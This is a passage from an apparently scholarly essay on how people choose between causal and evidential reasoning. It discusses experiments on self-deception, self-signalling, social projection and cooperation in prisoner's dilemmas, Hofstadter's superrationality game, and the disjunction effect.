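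Causal and evidential advice agree in all of these cases. The two fertilizers in the first experiment were uncorrelated, and nothing caused both the use of a fertilizer and the blooming. A student who ignored causation and counted cases would have found that plants bloomed 75% of the time with Fertilizer 1 and 37.5% of the time with Fertilizer 2. With two working fertilizers, the figures would have been 70% and 50%. Fertilizer 1 comes out ahead each time, as it does in the causal calculation. To separate the theories, Nichols and Danks would have needed something like a hidden difference in soil, with the better soil both attracting gardeners who use a certain fertilizer and making the flowers bloom.

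In *Repeated causal decision making*, Hagmayer and Meder found a similar competence when people decide repeatedly and learn from the results. Participants used the feedback to build a causal model, even when they had no initial idea of how things worked. When the decision problem changed, they used the model to adapt, which they could not have done if they had only memorized which option worked best.

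In the wider research on causal reasoning, Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people's judgments usually move in the direction a correct calculation would require, but by less than they should. One common error is directly relevant to Newcomb-like dilemmas. If two effects share a single cause, and people already know that the cause is present, learning about one effect should not change their estimate of the other, but it often does.

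An experiment by Park and Sloman, which Ambuehl and colleagues report, suggests why. Participants read about causes that each had two effects. For example, living in Africa leads people to wear sunglasses and long sleeves. When intense sunlight explained both effects, participants who learned that one was absent lowered their estimate of the other from 75.8 to 66.5 on average, although they knew the cause was present. When the effects had separate explanations, such as long sleeves protecting against malaria, the estimate fell only from 75.1 to 72.0. A likely reason is that people add details the story leaves out. Someone in Africa who doesn't wear long sleeves may live where the sun is weaker, and so may not need sunglasses.

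This is sensible reasoning about the real world, but it makes experiments harder to interpret. A participant who is told that a correlation comes entirely from a common cause may still assume some further connection, including a real effect of the act. As with Newcomb's problem, choosing the act would then look like evidential reasoning when it was causal reasoning from a richer model.

### The cold-water experiment

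Quattrone and Tversky gave people a reason to act on a correlation they could not influence. Their 38 undergraduates took part at a medical facility, which made the cover story easier to believe. The participants first kept a forearm in cold water until they could no longer stand it. According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the researchers then told them that some people are born with a heart condition that makes life shorter and less enjoyable. The effect of exercise on a person's tolerance for cold supposedly revealed whether they had it. Some participants were told that the condition raises tolerance after exercise, and others were told that it lowers it. Charts showed how long people with and without the condition tend to live.

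Everyone then pedaled an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the cold-water test. Most participants' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart.

An inborn heart condition affects both how long a person can tolerate holding an arm in cold water and how long they live, but keeping the arm in the water can't change the condition. The causal model theory therefore predicts that people will ignore the link between tolerance and lifespan and take the arm out when it hurts too much. An evidential reasoner would keep it in a little longer or take it out a little sooner, whichever was a sign of a healthier heart.

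The design rules out some simpler explanations, such as practice, numbness or a wish to look tough, because each would have changed tolerance the second time in the same direction for everyone. However, getting good news meant enduring more pain only for the participants who had to hold on longer, since those who had to give up sooner were spared some.

Suggestion is harder to rule out. A healthy young student may assume that their heart is sound and expect the water to feel the way it supposedly does to people with sound hearts. Expectations can change how much pain people feel, so the student's tolerance would change in the predicted direction without any wish to produce a good result.

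According to the popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 participants denied that the information about hearts had influenced them, and 60% of those 29 believed that their hearts were healthy. The 60% is hard to interpret because, in a group that small, it is compatible with people having picked one of the two heart types at random. The denials are more informative because people who thought that evidential reasoning was a good way to choose would have no reason to hide it. They could just say that they had held on because it was the better sign. Either most participants had not tried to change their result, or they had tried and had not admitted it, perhaps even to themselves.

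Mijović-Prelec and Prelec discuss a reading by the philosopher Alfred Mele that falls between these two. In Mele's view, the desire for a long and healthy life leads people both to try to change their tolerance and to believe that they are not trying. On this reading, nobody intends to deceive themselves, so the experiment is an ordinary case of wishful thinking.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that wishful thinking would have to do more here than bias how people interpret existing evidence, as it does when heavy coffee drinkers find fault with a study that links coffee to cancer. The participants in the cold-water experiment had to produce the evidence. To do that, something in them had to keep track of both when they would naturally have taken their arm out and when they were going to take it out instead. This objection is fair if participants were aiming at a particular length of time.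 It is weaker if they were just a bit more willing to put up with pain, which would not require such exact tracking.

### Choosing an act and reading it as a symptom

Hagmayer and Sloman treated self-deception as faulty causal inference, and later studied with Philip Fernbach how the fault might arise. Their explanation starts from the fact that how long a person endures cold water has at least two causes: the body, including the supposed condition of the heart, and how hard the person tries.

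When an outcome has two possible causes, learning that one occurred normally makes the other less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away. In an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, people read an essay in support of Fidel Castro. They knew there was a 50% chance that its author had chosen a side freely and a 50% chance that the side had been assigned at random. When they learned that the side had been assigned, they became much less confident that the author favored Castro. Strictly, their opinion should have returned to what it was before they read the essay.

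A participant who deliberately held on longer in the cold is like that assigned author. Effort explains the extra seconds, so they are no longer a sign of a healthy heart. The participant can take the result as good news only by ignoring that effort when explaining it.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, propose that people manage this by seeing the act as partly chosen and partly the result of factors outside their control. Because it is often unclear how much each contributed, people can give more weight to the outside factors when that leads to a more flattering conclusion.

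A simple formula, in the notation used earlier for Newcomb's problem, makes this idea more precise. Let *m* be the weight that a person puts on the uncontrolled path, and let *s* be the hidden state, here the condition of the heart. Their belief about *s* after the act *a* is then

P<sub>*m*</sub>(*s* | *a*) = *m* · P(*s* | *a*) + (1 − *m*) · P(*s*)

Suppose a participant starts out 50% confident of having a healthy heart, and a long time in the water would justify 80% confidence if the body alone had determined that time. Someone who thinks they wholly chose the time (*m* = 0) stays at 50%. Someone who thinks they half chose it rises to 65%, and someone who thinks they had no choice rises to 80%.

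If the person uses this blended belief to decide, the value of each act is *m* times its evidential expected utility plus (1 − *m*) times its causal expected utility. This is Nozick's weighted sum, with *m* as the evidential weight. So a person who fully accepts causal decision theory but is unsure how far their act is up to them might look like a mixture of the two kinds of reasoner.

The two interpretations differ in what should change the weight. Nozick's weights express how much authority a person gives to each way of valuing acts, and there is no obvious reason they should depend on how an experimenter words the feedback. The weight *m* is a belief about the origins of an act, so it should fall when anything makes the person's own contribution more noticeable.

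*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments on this question. Participants tracked dots as quickly as they could. Some learned that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Some received vague feedback on their performance, and others received precise values. Participants showed signs of self-deception only when the feedback was vague.

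This result is hard to explain with a fixed evidential weight, because the supposed link between speed and intelligence gave an evidential reasoner just as much reason to adjust their speed when the feedback was precise. It also counts somewhat against suggestion as an explanation, since people's expectations about their own intelligence did not depend on how the researchers worded the feedback. But precise feedback may have had other effects, such as drawing attention to the task itself or making people worry that someone would notice them slowing down.

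Fernbach and colleagues examined effort more directly. In their first experiment, which was close to the cold-water experiment but used a different trait, women took a test of pain tolerance that was supposedly linked to the future quality of their skin. The women changed their tolerance to get a favorable result, but rated their own effort as if they had done the opposite. A second experiment found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures and believed their performance reflected their self-control.

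If participants had been unaware of a small change in effort, their ratings should have been unrelated to it. One would expect ratings that go the opposite way from people who are explaining their effort away, but also from people who know they cheated and would rather not tell the researcher. Effort ratings cannot easily separate these two cases, because someone who is lying and someone who is self-deceived would give the same answer. Suggestion could also explain the ratings. If the test hurt less because a woman expected it to, she could hold out longer and truthfully report less effort.

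Later work extends the finding about vagueness to other kinds of self-deception. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), some participants took a test with hints to the answers. They used the hints and came to think well of their performance, in effect crediting their ability for results that came from the hints. They were still deceiving themselves on a second test. The researchers then gave some of them real negative feedback, some ambiguous negative feedback, and others none. With real feedback, the self-deception was gone by the third test. Ambiguous feedback reduced it, but it was still present in the fourth.

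The participants in that study could overlook the external help they had, whereas people in the cold water could overlook only their own effort. In these studies, people took a result they had arranged as a sign of what they were like, and did so less when the facts were clear. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026), which measured the skin's electrical activity while people lied or told the truth, also suggests that uncertain feedback may encourage self-deception. The paper presents this only as speculation, alongside the possibility that participants were knowingly telling a partial lie.

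### A utility for what an act reveals

Fernbach and colleagues attribute the departure from causal reasoning to people's beliefs about why they acted, whereas Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec had earlier attributed it to what people want. Their 1995 self-signalling model assumes that people get satisfaction from what their acts reveal about them, as well as from what the acts cause.

The model concerns a characteristic θ that matters to a person, that the person cannot discover by introspection, and that their acts may reveal. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take the cold-water experiment as their standard example, with θ as the person's sensitivity to cold. Let θ° be its true value and *x* the number of seconds in the water. The total utility of choosing *x* is

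V(*x*, θ°) = u(*x*, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) · p(θ | *x*)

The first term is outcome utility, here the discomfort of *x* seconds in the water. In the second term, v(θ) is the relief or anxiety the person would feel on discovering that the characteristic had the value θ. The model multiplies v(θ) by the probability of θ given the choice, sums the products over all values of θ, and weights the total by λ. Strictly, diagnostic utility is the improvement in this total over what the person expected before choosing. That earlier expectation is the same whichever act they choose, so it drops out of the comparison.

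To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that a participant would naturally stop at 40 seconds and that continuing to 60 adds 3 units of discomfort. Learning that their heart is healthy is worth 10 units, and learning that it is unhealthy is worth −10. If the participant takes the result at face value, 60 seconds means an 80% chance of a healthy heart and 40 seconds means a 20% chance. The expected value of the news is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 units after 60 seconds, and −6 units after 40. Holding on raises this value by 12 units, so the participant will do it if 12λ is greater than 3, or λ is above 0.25.

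Suppose the participant understands that anyone in their place would hold on for 60 seconds. Holding on is then no longer a good sign, so their confidence stays at 50%, which is worth 0. But stopping at 40 seconds might still look like a bad sign. If it would lower their confidence to 20%, holding on avoids a loss of 6 units and is worth the pain whenever λ is above 0.5. People can therefore keep producing signs they don't believe, because failing to produce them would be worse. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec allow for this case, writing that people who are fully aware of what they are doing may feel compelled to make self-deceptive statements that have no effect on what they believe.

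The mixed-belief account cannot easily explain such behavior, since it relies on people overlooking their own contribution. But the self-signalling model does not by itself explain why precise feedback made self-deception disappear. It must also assume that precise feedback changes how people interpret their acts, which brings it close to Fernbach and colleagues' account. The two probably describe different parts of the same process, with the self-signalling model explaining why people want the good sign and the mixed-belief account explaining how they manage to believe it.

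Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also ran an experiment with money at stake. Participants competed at sorting items into categories and repeatedly judged how well they were doing. These judgments could not improve their performance, but could make them feel more likely to win. The financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves, as the model predicts. People who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that these people did not realize they were doing it, while the heaviest self-deceivers no longer found their own judgments convincing.

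In several other studies, people seem to choose acts for what those acts indicate. For example, they adjust their answers to personality questionnaires to match a profile that predicts success, and they change how much they pledge to charity. Quattrone and Tversky's voting experiment is another example, and other researchers have applied the idea to self-control. *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* (2020) proposes that self-signalling may also explain some choices in multiplayer games that otherwise look irrational.

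It is less clear that any of these people reason evidentially. Bodner and Prelec call their subject non-causal motivation because holding an arm in cold water doesn't affect the heart. But it does affect how the person feels. If v(θ) is the relief of believing that one is healthy, then holding on causes that relief, and a strictly causal reasoner who wants it has a reason to hold on. Only someone who counts the longer life itself as a reason to hold on is reasoning evidentially. If both expected to forget the test as soon as it was over, the causal reasoner would have little reason to endure the extra pain, while the evidential reasoner would have the same reason as before.

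## Cooperating because others are likely to choose as you do

People in the cold-water experiment seem to have treated an act as a sign of what they were like. An act can also look like a sign of what other people will do. The psychologist Joachim Krueger has used *social projection*, the tendency to predict that others will choose as we do, to explain why people cooperate with strangers who could take advantage of them.

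Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, describes how this reasoning works in a prisoner's dilemma. A player does not know what her partner will do, but she expects to end up doing what most people do. So she predicts that her partner will probably cooperate if she cooperates and probably defect if she defects. She uses these predictions to work out what each choice is worth, and cooperates if cooperating is worth more. This is evidential reasoning, which Krueger calls purely diagnostic because the player need not believe that she can *make* her partner cooperate. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, define evidential reasoning in games in much the same way, and think it may explain behavior in elections and public-goods games that standard game theory does not.

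What matters for the choice is the difference between the two predictions, which we can call the *projection gap*:

δ = P(partner cooperates | you cooperate) − P(partner cooperates | you defect)

Suppose that each of two players can pay a cost K to give the other a larger amount G. Paying is cooperating. An evidential reasoner pays if

δG > K,

while a causal reasoner, who takes the partner's choice as fixed, keeps the money. If it costs $1 to give $3, the gap must be more than a third. This is Naito and Shirado's version of Newcomb's problem again, since a predictor with the break-even accuracy of 66.7% produces a gap of exactly a third.

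A player who is 90% sure that her partner will pay, whether or not she pays herself, has no evidential reason to pay, even though she expects cooperation. Her partner is equally likely to pay in either case, so the gap between the two probabilities is zero.

This is a problem for the most natural account of projection, in which a person feels drawn to cooperate, infers that others feel the same way, and becomes more hopeful that her partner will cooperate. She has all of that evidence before she acts, so if she defects anyway, she has no new reason to think that her partner lacked the feeling. Like the smoker who has already noticed the desire to smoke, she learns little from the act itself. For the gap to be large, she must learn something from her final choice that she did not learn from her inclination, perhaps because she thinks her partner will go through the same deliberation to the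 end.

### A letter to twenty friends

*Scientific American* columnist Douglas Hofstadter tried this out informally in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which he would play against the choices of the other nineteen (Hofstadter, 1985). Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If only one of a pair defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would receive $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. He told them to try only to maximize their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

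Hofstadter hoped they would all cooperate. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without influencing each other, and he thought that equally rational people with the same problem must also reach the same answer. If all the answers will match, each player gets either $57 because everyone cooperates or $19 because everyone defects. He called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He thought the argument held even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the table.

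Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter prints gave his argument for cooperating. One had flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said, in effect, that he would rather be swindled than be a swindler, and another friend did not want an international magazine to report that he had defected. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but concluded that his choice could not affect anybody else's.

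Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He used his inclination as evidence about the others but did not treat his final choice as further evidence, so his projection gap was zero.

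Hofstadter's sample was only twenty of his friends, and they knew he might publish their answers. Still, their replies show that clever people may not draw his conclusion from their similarity, even when they are strongly encouraged to think about it.

A LessWrong post, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, argues that defecting was correct in Hofstadter's 1983 game because your choice is evidence only about people who reason in the same reflexive way as you, and hardly anyone reasoned that way. Suppose *n* of the other nineteen players will choose whatever you choose, and *k* of the rest will cooperate regardless. Under Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating earns you 3(*n* + *k*) dollars and defecting earns you 19 + 4*k*, so cooperating is better if 3*n* is greater than 19 + *k*. If six players would cooperate regardless, at least nine others must choose as you do for cooperating to be better.

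Projection can also make people *less* cooperative. A friend of Hofstadter's, the mathematician Bob Wolf, invented a dilemma in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth the risk if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%, which requires each of them to be about 89% likely to do so. Someone who notices herself wavering has evidence that the others are wavering too, and that may be enough to make her push.

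### How much one choice can tell you

Another argument for projecting does not require people to reason alike. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, trace it to the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Your own choice is a sample of one from the population your partner belongs to, so it is some evidence of what your partner will choose.

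The size of the effect depends on what else you know. Suppose you start out considering every possible share of cooperators equally likely. By the usual updating rule, seeing one person cooperate raises your estimate of the share from a half to two-thirds, and seeing one person defect lowers it to a third. If that person is you, the projection gap is the difference between those two estimates, a third. A gap of that size is just enough to break even when it costs you $1 to give your partner $3. It is too small for Hofstadter's payoffs, which require a gap of about 0.43 if you think your partner is as likely to match you when you cooperate as when you defect.

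The gap shrinks quickly with experience. If you have seen *n* other people choose, it is 1/(*n* + 3), or one in thirteen after ten people. Most adults have seen many people cooperate or not, so their own choice should hardly change their estimate of what their partner will do, unless they think this partner is especially similar to them.

Krueger writes that a person's final decision is by definition more likely to be the majority's choice than the minority's. This is true of a person picked at random, but he overlooks that a player who knows most people defect in a game also knows that cooperating would put her in the minority, so she cannot treat her own cooperation as a sign that her partner will cooperate. The sample-of-one argument works best for people in a new situation who know little about others' behavior, which may well describe many participants in one-off experiments.

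### The voter's illusion

In a large election, a person could see their own choice as evidence of what millions of others will choose. Quattrone and Tversky tested this in a second experiment, published with the cold-water study. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election, and asked whether they would vote.

According to graduate students' notes on the paper, Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, participants imagined that they supported Party A in a state with four million supporters of each of two parties and four million independents. Under one theory, the two parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, so the independents decide the election. Under the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

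One more ballot has the same tiny effect on the result whether supporters' turnout decides the election or the two parties' turnouts rise and fall together, so only an evidential reasoner has more reason to vote in one case than in the other. If a supporter of Party A takes her own decision as a sign of what people like her will do, her voting is evidence that her party will win in the first case, but tells her nothing about the result in the second. More participants said they would vote when they had read that supporters' turnout was decisive.

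This looks like evidential reasoning, but the same participants were also more likely to think that their decision would affect whether other supporters voted. If they meant this literally, they were reasoning causally, and what Quattrone and Tversky called the voter's illusion was a false belief about their influence on others. Quattrone and Tversky's account is consistent with this reading, since they expected the turnout theory to let people imagine that they could induce like-minded people to vote.

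A supporter could also respond to the turnout theory without thinking about what her vote indicates or causes. Being told that her party wins if its supporters show up makes staying at home feel like letting the party down. Wikisum also objects that people may not do in real life what they say they would do on a questionnaire. That worry is fair here because saying you would vote takes no time or trouble.

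In 2004, Melissa Acevedo and Krueger proposed two self-centered sources of the decision to vote, the voter's illusion and a belief in one's own relevance. Their 2005 paper, *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, then applied the evidential explanation to games between two people. Toma and Woltin cite a review of this work by Krueger, Theresa DiDonato and David Freestone. According to the review, people who project more strongly are more likely to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and to intend to vote or contribute to a public good.

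### Generosity and team spirit as rivals

In that 2012 review, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone turned the idea into a general theory, proposing that people cooperate to the extent they believe others behave as they do. They offered this as a replacement for explanations based on morality and for those that treat cooperation as a mistake. A later summary, *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation*, says the theory correctly predicts how cooperation varies with the payoffs.

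However, varying the payoffs is a weak test of whether players project. Suppose a player does not project, but values a dollar for her partner at a fraction α of a dollar for herself. She pays K to give her partner G whenever αG is greater than K. This is the evidential condition with α in place of δ, so generosity and projection predict the same changes in cooperation when the payoffs change.

In most of the dilemmas discussed here, a player can care less about her partner than about herself and still find cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. With Hofstadter's payoffs, she need only value her partner's dollar at a little over two-thirds of her own, and if it costs $1 to give $3, a little over a third is enough. For these dilemmas, Krueger is therefore wrong to argue against generosity as an explanation for cooperation on the ground that people would have to care more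 about others than about themselves.

People cooperate less with outsiders than with members of their own groups, but this difference does not easily separate the explanations either. Krueger reports that people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have no firm expectations about outsiders. Projecting less onto outsiders would explain the lower cooperation, but so would caring less about them. However, Toma and Woltin describe research in which people also projected onto another group when they saw no conflict between it and their own.

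Generosity fails to explain behavior in one simple game. Two players each pick left or right. They win a large prize if both pick left, a small one if both pick right, and nothing if they differ. Caring about your partner makes both prizes more valuable to you but doesn't help you predict which side your partner will pick. Projection does give you a reason to pick left if your partner will probably match your choice. But a causal reasoner will also pick left if they expect other people to find it the obvious choice.

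Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jody Rose explain such choices by *team reasoning*, in which people ask what would be best for the group and then do their part. In one of their experiments, participants played five games with three options each, and most chose the option that would give the two players the largest total, although game theory recommended a different one. Krueger replied that evidential reasoning predicts the same choice, because a player who expects her partner to match her will also want the option that is best when both take it. Since both explanations predict the same choice, the experiment cannot show that people use either kind of reasoning.

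### Varying why the choices match

In *Causality in Solving Economic Problems* (2010), Robinson, Sloman and colleagues also varied the causal story behind a correlation, this time between two people's choices. About 110 students at Georgia Tech worked through six imaginary business problems with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, the student works for the Bank of Japan and must buy either dollars or euros, while a competitor faces the same choice. Buying dollars is the cooperative choice, because each gains $1 billion if both buy dollars and $100 million if both buy euros. If only one buys euros, that one gains $1.2 billion and the other gains $50 million.

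In every problem, the competitor had made the same choice as the student 90% of the time in the past. In the *direct-cause* problems, the competitor had waited to see the student's choice and based their own on it. In the *common-cause* problems, both had chosen independently based on the same outside factors, such as economic data. The remaining problems didn't explain why the choices matched.

If the 90% still applies, buying dollars has an evidential expected value of $905 million, compared with $210 million for buying euros.

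| Reason for the match | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor follows the student | Cooperates | Cooperates | 49% |
| Both respond to the same facts | Defects | Cooperates | 36% |
| None given | Depends on what they assume | Cooperates | 34% |

Robinson and colleagues see this as support for Sloman and Hagmayer's theory that people choose using a causal model. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, and evidential reasoning alone cannot explain it. But the difference is only 13 percentage points, while the pure form of the theory would predict close to 100.

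In the first row, half of the students defected even though cooperating was the better choice under both causal and evidential reasoning, with about $700 million in imaginary profit at stake. Some must have ignored or disbelieved the 90%, or cared more about beating the competitor. Since so many departed from both theories in the easy case, the 36% in the second row cannot be the share who reason evidentially. The experiment also had no problem in which the two choices were unrelated, which would have shown how many students cooperate for other reasons.

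A careful evidential reasoner might also defect in the second row. The two sides' past choices matched because both were reading the same economic data. A student who instead decides by studying a table of payoffs might reasonably doubt that the competitor will still match her nine times in ten.

The students' written reasons are better evidence that some people reasoned evidentially. On one common-cause problem, the researchers classified 28.8% of students as weighing the payoffs by their probabilities and 47.7% as choosing the option that paid more regardless of the probabilities. About 81% of the first group cooperated, so roughly 23% of all the students appear to have used the 90% as an evidential reasoner would, even though their choice couldn't influence the competitor. But the students wrote their reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying choices they had made on other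 grounds.

The same caution applies to the paper's most dramatic numbers, from the two problems with no stated explanation. Students whose reasons implied that they could influence the competitor cooperated 88% and 96% of the time, compared with 6% and 18% for those whose reasons implied a common cause. Someone who has just cooperated can easily say she was trying to get the competitor to do the same, even if she hadn't thought of it beforehand. The effect of problem order is firmer evidence, because the researchers controlled the order. Students who had started with a direct-cause problem cooperated 44% of the time when they later got no explanation, compared with 29% for the others. They seem to have carried the idea of influence over to the later problems.

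Robinson and colleagues also varied whether the competitor chose at the same time as the student or afterwards. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more when the other person has not chosen yet, perhaps because they feel they still have some control. In this study, the timing made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, 109 students imagined owning a French winery and setting a high or low price. They rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to undercut a competitor. Among students who worked silently, the average was 59.7 if the competitor had been following their prices and 78.7 if both wineries had been pricing by the quality of the wine. Among students who thought aloud as they decided, the averages were 36.4 and 42.4, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

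The students' recorded thoughts are useful because they do not depend on hindsight. About 20% mentioned influencing the competitor, and 14% mentioned being fair. Students who thought aloud also cooperated much more overall, possibly because someone was listening. The students evidently had several motives, even though the researchers had chosen a problem about wine prices to avoid moral pressure.

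### Whether belief drives choice or choice drives belief

Evidence for projection is often a correlation between cooperating and expecting others to cooperate. Suppose that cooperators put the chance of their partner cooperating at 75%, on average, and defectors put it at 35%. The projection gap is the difference between two predictions made by the same person, one for if they cooperate and one for if they defect, so the 40-point difference between the groups doesn't measure it. Each person's estimate may be the same whichever they choose, in which case nobody in either group would have an evidential reason to cooperate.

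Two ordinary explanations would account for this pattern without anyone treating their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. In one, cooperators like cooperating and assume that other people do too. This taste explains both their choice and their belief, and the belief doesn't influence the choice. In the other, the belief comes first, perhaps because a person has mostly dealt with trustworthy people. It influences her choice, but only because she prefers to cooperate with people who cooperate.

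These objections to the evidential account are serious because both parts of them have independent support. Research cited in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) shows that many people cooperate only if they expect the other person to.

Krueger, Ullrich and Chen studied a game that helps separate the explanations, because matching your partner is a poor idea in it. In a volunteer's dilemma, one of two people needs to make a sacrifice for the benefit of both. With their standard payoffs, a volunteer gets 1 whatever the other does. Someone who holds back gets 2 if the other volunteers and 0 if neither does. If you expect your partner to volunteer, you do better to hold back.

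When the best response is to do the opposite of one's partner, people who first formed an expectation and then responded to it would show a negative correlation between expectation and choice. Across studies with over 1,000 participants, the correlation was positive, with people who volunteered tending to expect the other person to volunteer too. However, when the researchers gave participants an expectation, participants became more likely to make the opposite choice, though the effect was smaller than it should have been. So people understood that they should do the opposite of their partner, and did not simply want to match. The positive correlation most likely arose because they based their expectations on what they were inclined to do themselves.

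This is good evidence that choices or inclinations shape beliefs, but it does not show that those beliefs then shape choices, as the evidential account requires. Krueger and colleagues regard it as an error to volunteer while expecting the other person to volunteer too, and for a self-interested causal reasoner it would be. But an evidential reasoner asks how likely the other person is to volunteer if she herself holds back. If that chance is below a half, volunteering is worth more to her than holding back, however confident she is that the other person will volunteer if she volunteers. The apparent error might therefore be evidential reasoning by someone who strongly expects others to choose as she does.

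Kindness might also explain this. In the first of the studies, 250 students at a Swiss university imagined a version with electric shocks, in which a volunteer takes one shock and both people take two if neither volunteers. Of the students, 87% said they would volunteer if their partner were the person closest to them, and 68% if it were a distant acquaintance. The first figure is higher than the researchers' benchmark of 75% for someone who cares about the partner as much as about herself, and the second is higher than their benchmark of 50% for someone who is purely self-interested. People may well be kinder to those they love and also more likely to expect them to choose as they do. Volunteering was easy in both cases because the shocks were imaginary.

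Hope may also shape beliefs about a partner. Toma and Woltin describe experiments, several of them their own, in which people rated their own personality and then a partner's. People saw the partner as more like themselves when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In later studies, they did so only if the joint task was likely to succeed. When they were told whose qualities would be responsible for the success, they did so only if those qualities were their own. These studies concern personality traits rather than choices, but they suggest that a person who has already decided to cooperate may come to see her partner as similar *because* of that decision. Toma and Woltin still think it is sensible for people to assume a partner is like them when they know little about the partner, but they doubt that people do this only because it is statistically sound.

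A sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding, more cleanly separates people's preferences from their beliefs about their partner's choice. The second player knows what her partner did, so her own choice cannot be evidence about it. If she cooperates in return, she has some other reason. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had participants play eight such games with different payoffs to examine how the temptation to defect affects people's willingness to return cooperation.

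Having the same people play both roles would reveal more. Someone who returns cooperation when she moves second, and who thinks others are like her, has a good reason to cooperate when she moves first. This reason is causal, because she expects her move to lead her partner to cooperate, so projection can produce cooperation in people who never reason evidentially. To test whether preferences also matter directly, an experimenter could tell first movers what share of second movers return cooperation, so that they don't have to guess from their own inclinations. If the people who return cooperation still cooperated more often than others when moving first, the difference would have to come from their preferences rather than their expectations.

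## Choices that fit neither theory

If a player cooperates only because it is a sign that her partner will too, she should stop once she knows what her partner did. Shafir and Tversky compared what people chose with and without this knowledge, in the session that ended with their Newcomb question.

In the design that Nasu and Maruyama (2026) describe in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, participants played a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, supposedly against a different student each time. Each game appeared in three versions. In the first, participants did not know the other player's move. In the second, they learned before choosing that the other player had defected, and in the third, that the other player had cooperated. The other students did not exist. A computer made their moves, as Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) note in *A Quantum Information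 Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*.

Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the other player's move.

This looks inconsistent, because the other player must have done one or the other. According to Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, someone who prefers an option if an event happens, and also if it doesn't, should prefer it without knowing which. Tversky and Shafir called violations of this principle the *disjunction effect*, in which people choose one option when they know whether the event happened, whatever the answer, and the other option when they don't know.

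The group averages put a lower bound on how often the same person defected in both informed versions of a game and cooperated in the uninformed one. A set here is one person's three encounters with the same game. Players cooperated with a known defector in 3% of sets and with a known cooperator in 16%, so at most 19% of sets included either. They cooperated in the uninformed version in 37% of sets, so at least 18% of sets fit the pattern.

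### Why an evidential reasoner would do the same

In an example of such a game from Busemeyer and colleagues, two cooperators get 20 each and two defectors get 10 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 25 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 5 and raises the other player's by 15, whatever the other does. An evidential reasoner cooperates if her projection gap is more than a third.

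Suppose she thinks her partner is 75% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 25% likely if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 16.25, and defecting is worth 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 10 = 13.75, so she cooperates. If she first learns what her partner did, her own choice no longer affects her estimate of it. Defecting then earns her 25 instead of 20 if her partner cooperated, and 10 instead of 5 if her partner defected, so she defects in both cases.

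This is the disjunction effect. An evidential reasoner can reject the sure-thing principle here because her own choice changes how likely she thinks each case is, and the principle doesn't account for that. The argument that she should defect because she would defect either way is the argument for two-boxing. The pattern in Shafir and Tversky's data is therefore a problem for causal decision theory but not, on its own, for evidential decision theory.

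These choices are also hard to explain by generosity. With these payoffs, someone who values a unit for the other player at more than a third of a unit for herself will cooperate in all three versions. If Shafir and Tversky's payoffs were similar, very few of their players can have been this generous, because only 3% cooperated with a known defector. A wish to return cooperation isn't enough to explain the choices either. A causal reasoner who wants to cooperate only with cooperators will cooperate when she knows the other player has, but only 16% did.

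*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, published in January 2026, examined generosity directly. First, 72 students divided money between themselves and a stranger in a standard test of generosity. At least a week later, they played 150 rounds, with the three versions in random order. The more generous students cooperated more in every version.

The researchers also used response times to separate a person's initial leaning toward cooperating or defecting from how strongly deliberation then pushed them toward defecting. The initial leaning toward cooperation was weaker when people knew the other player had defected than when they did not know the other player's move. When they knew the other player had cooperated, it was on average the same as when they did not know. Deliberation pushed people less strongly toward defecting when they did not know the other player's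 move than when they knew it, whichever move it was.

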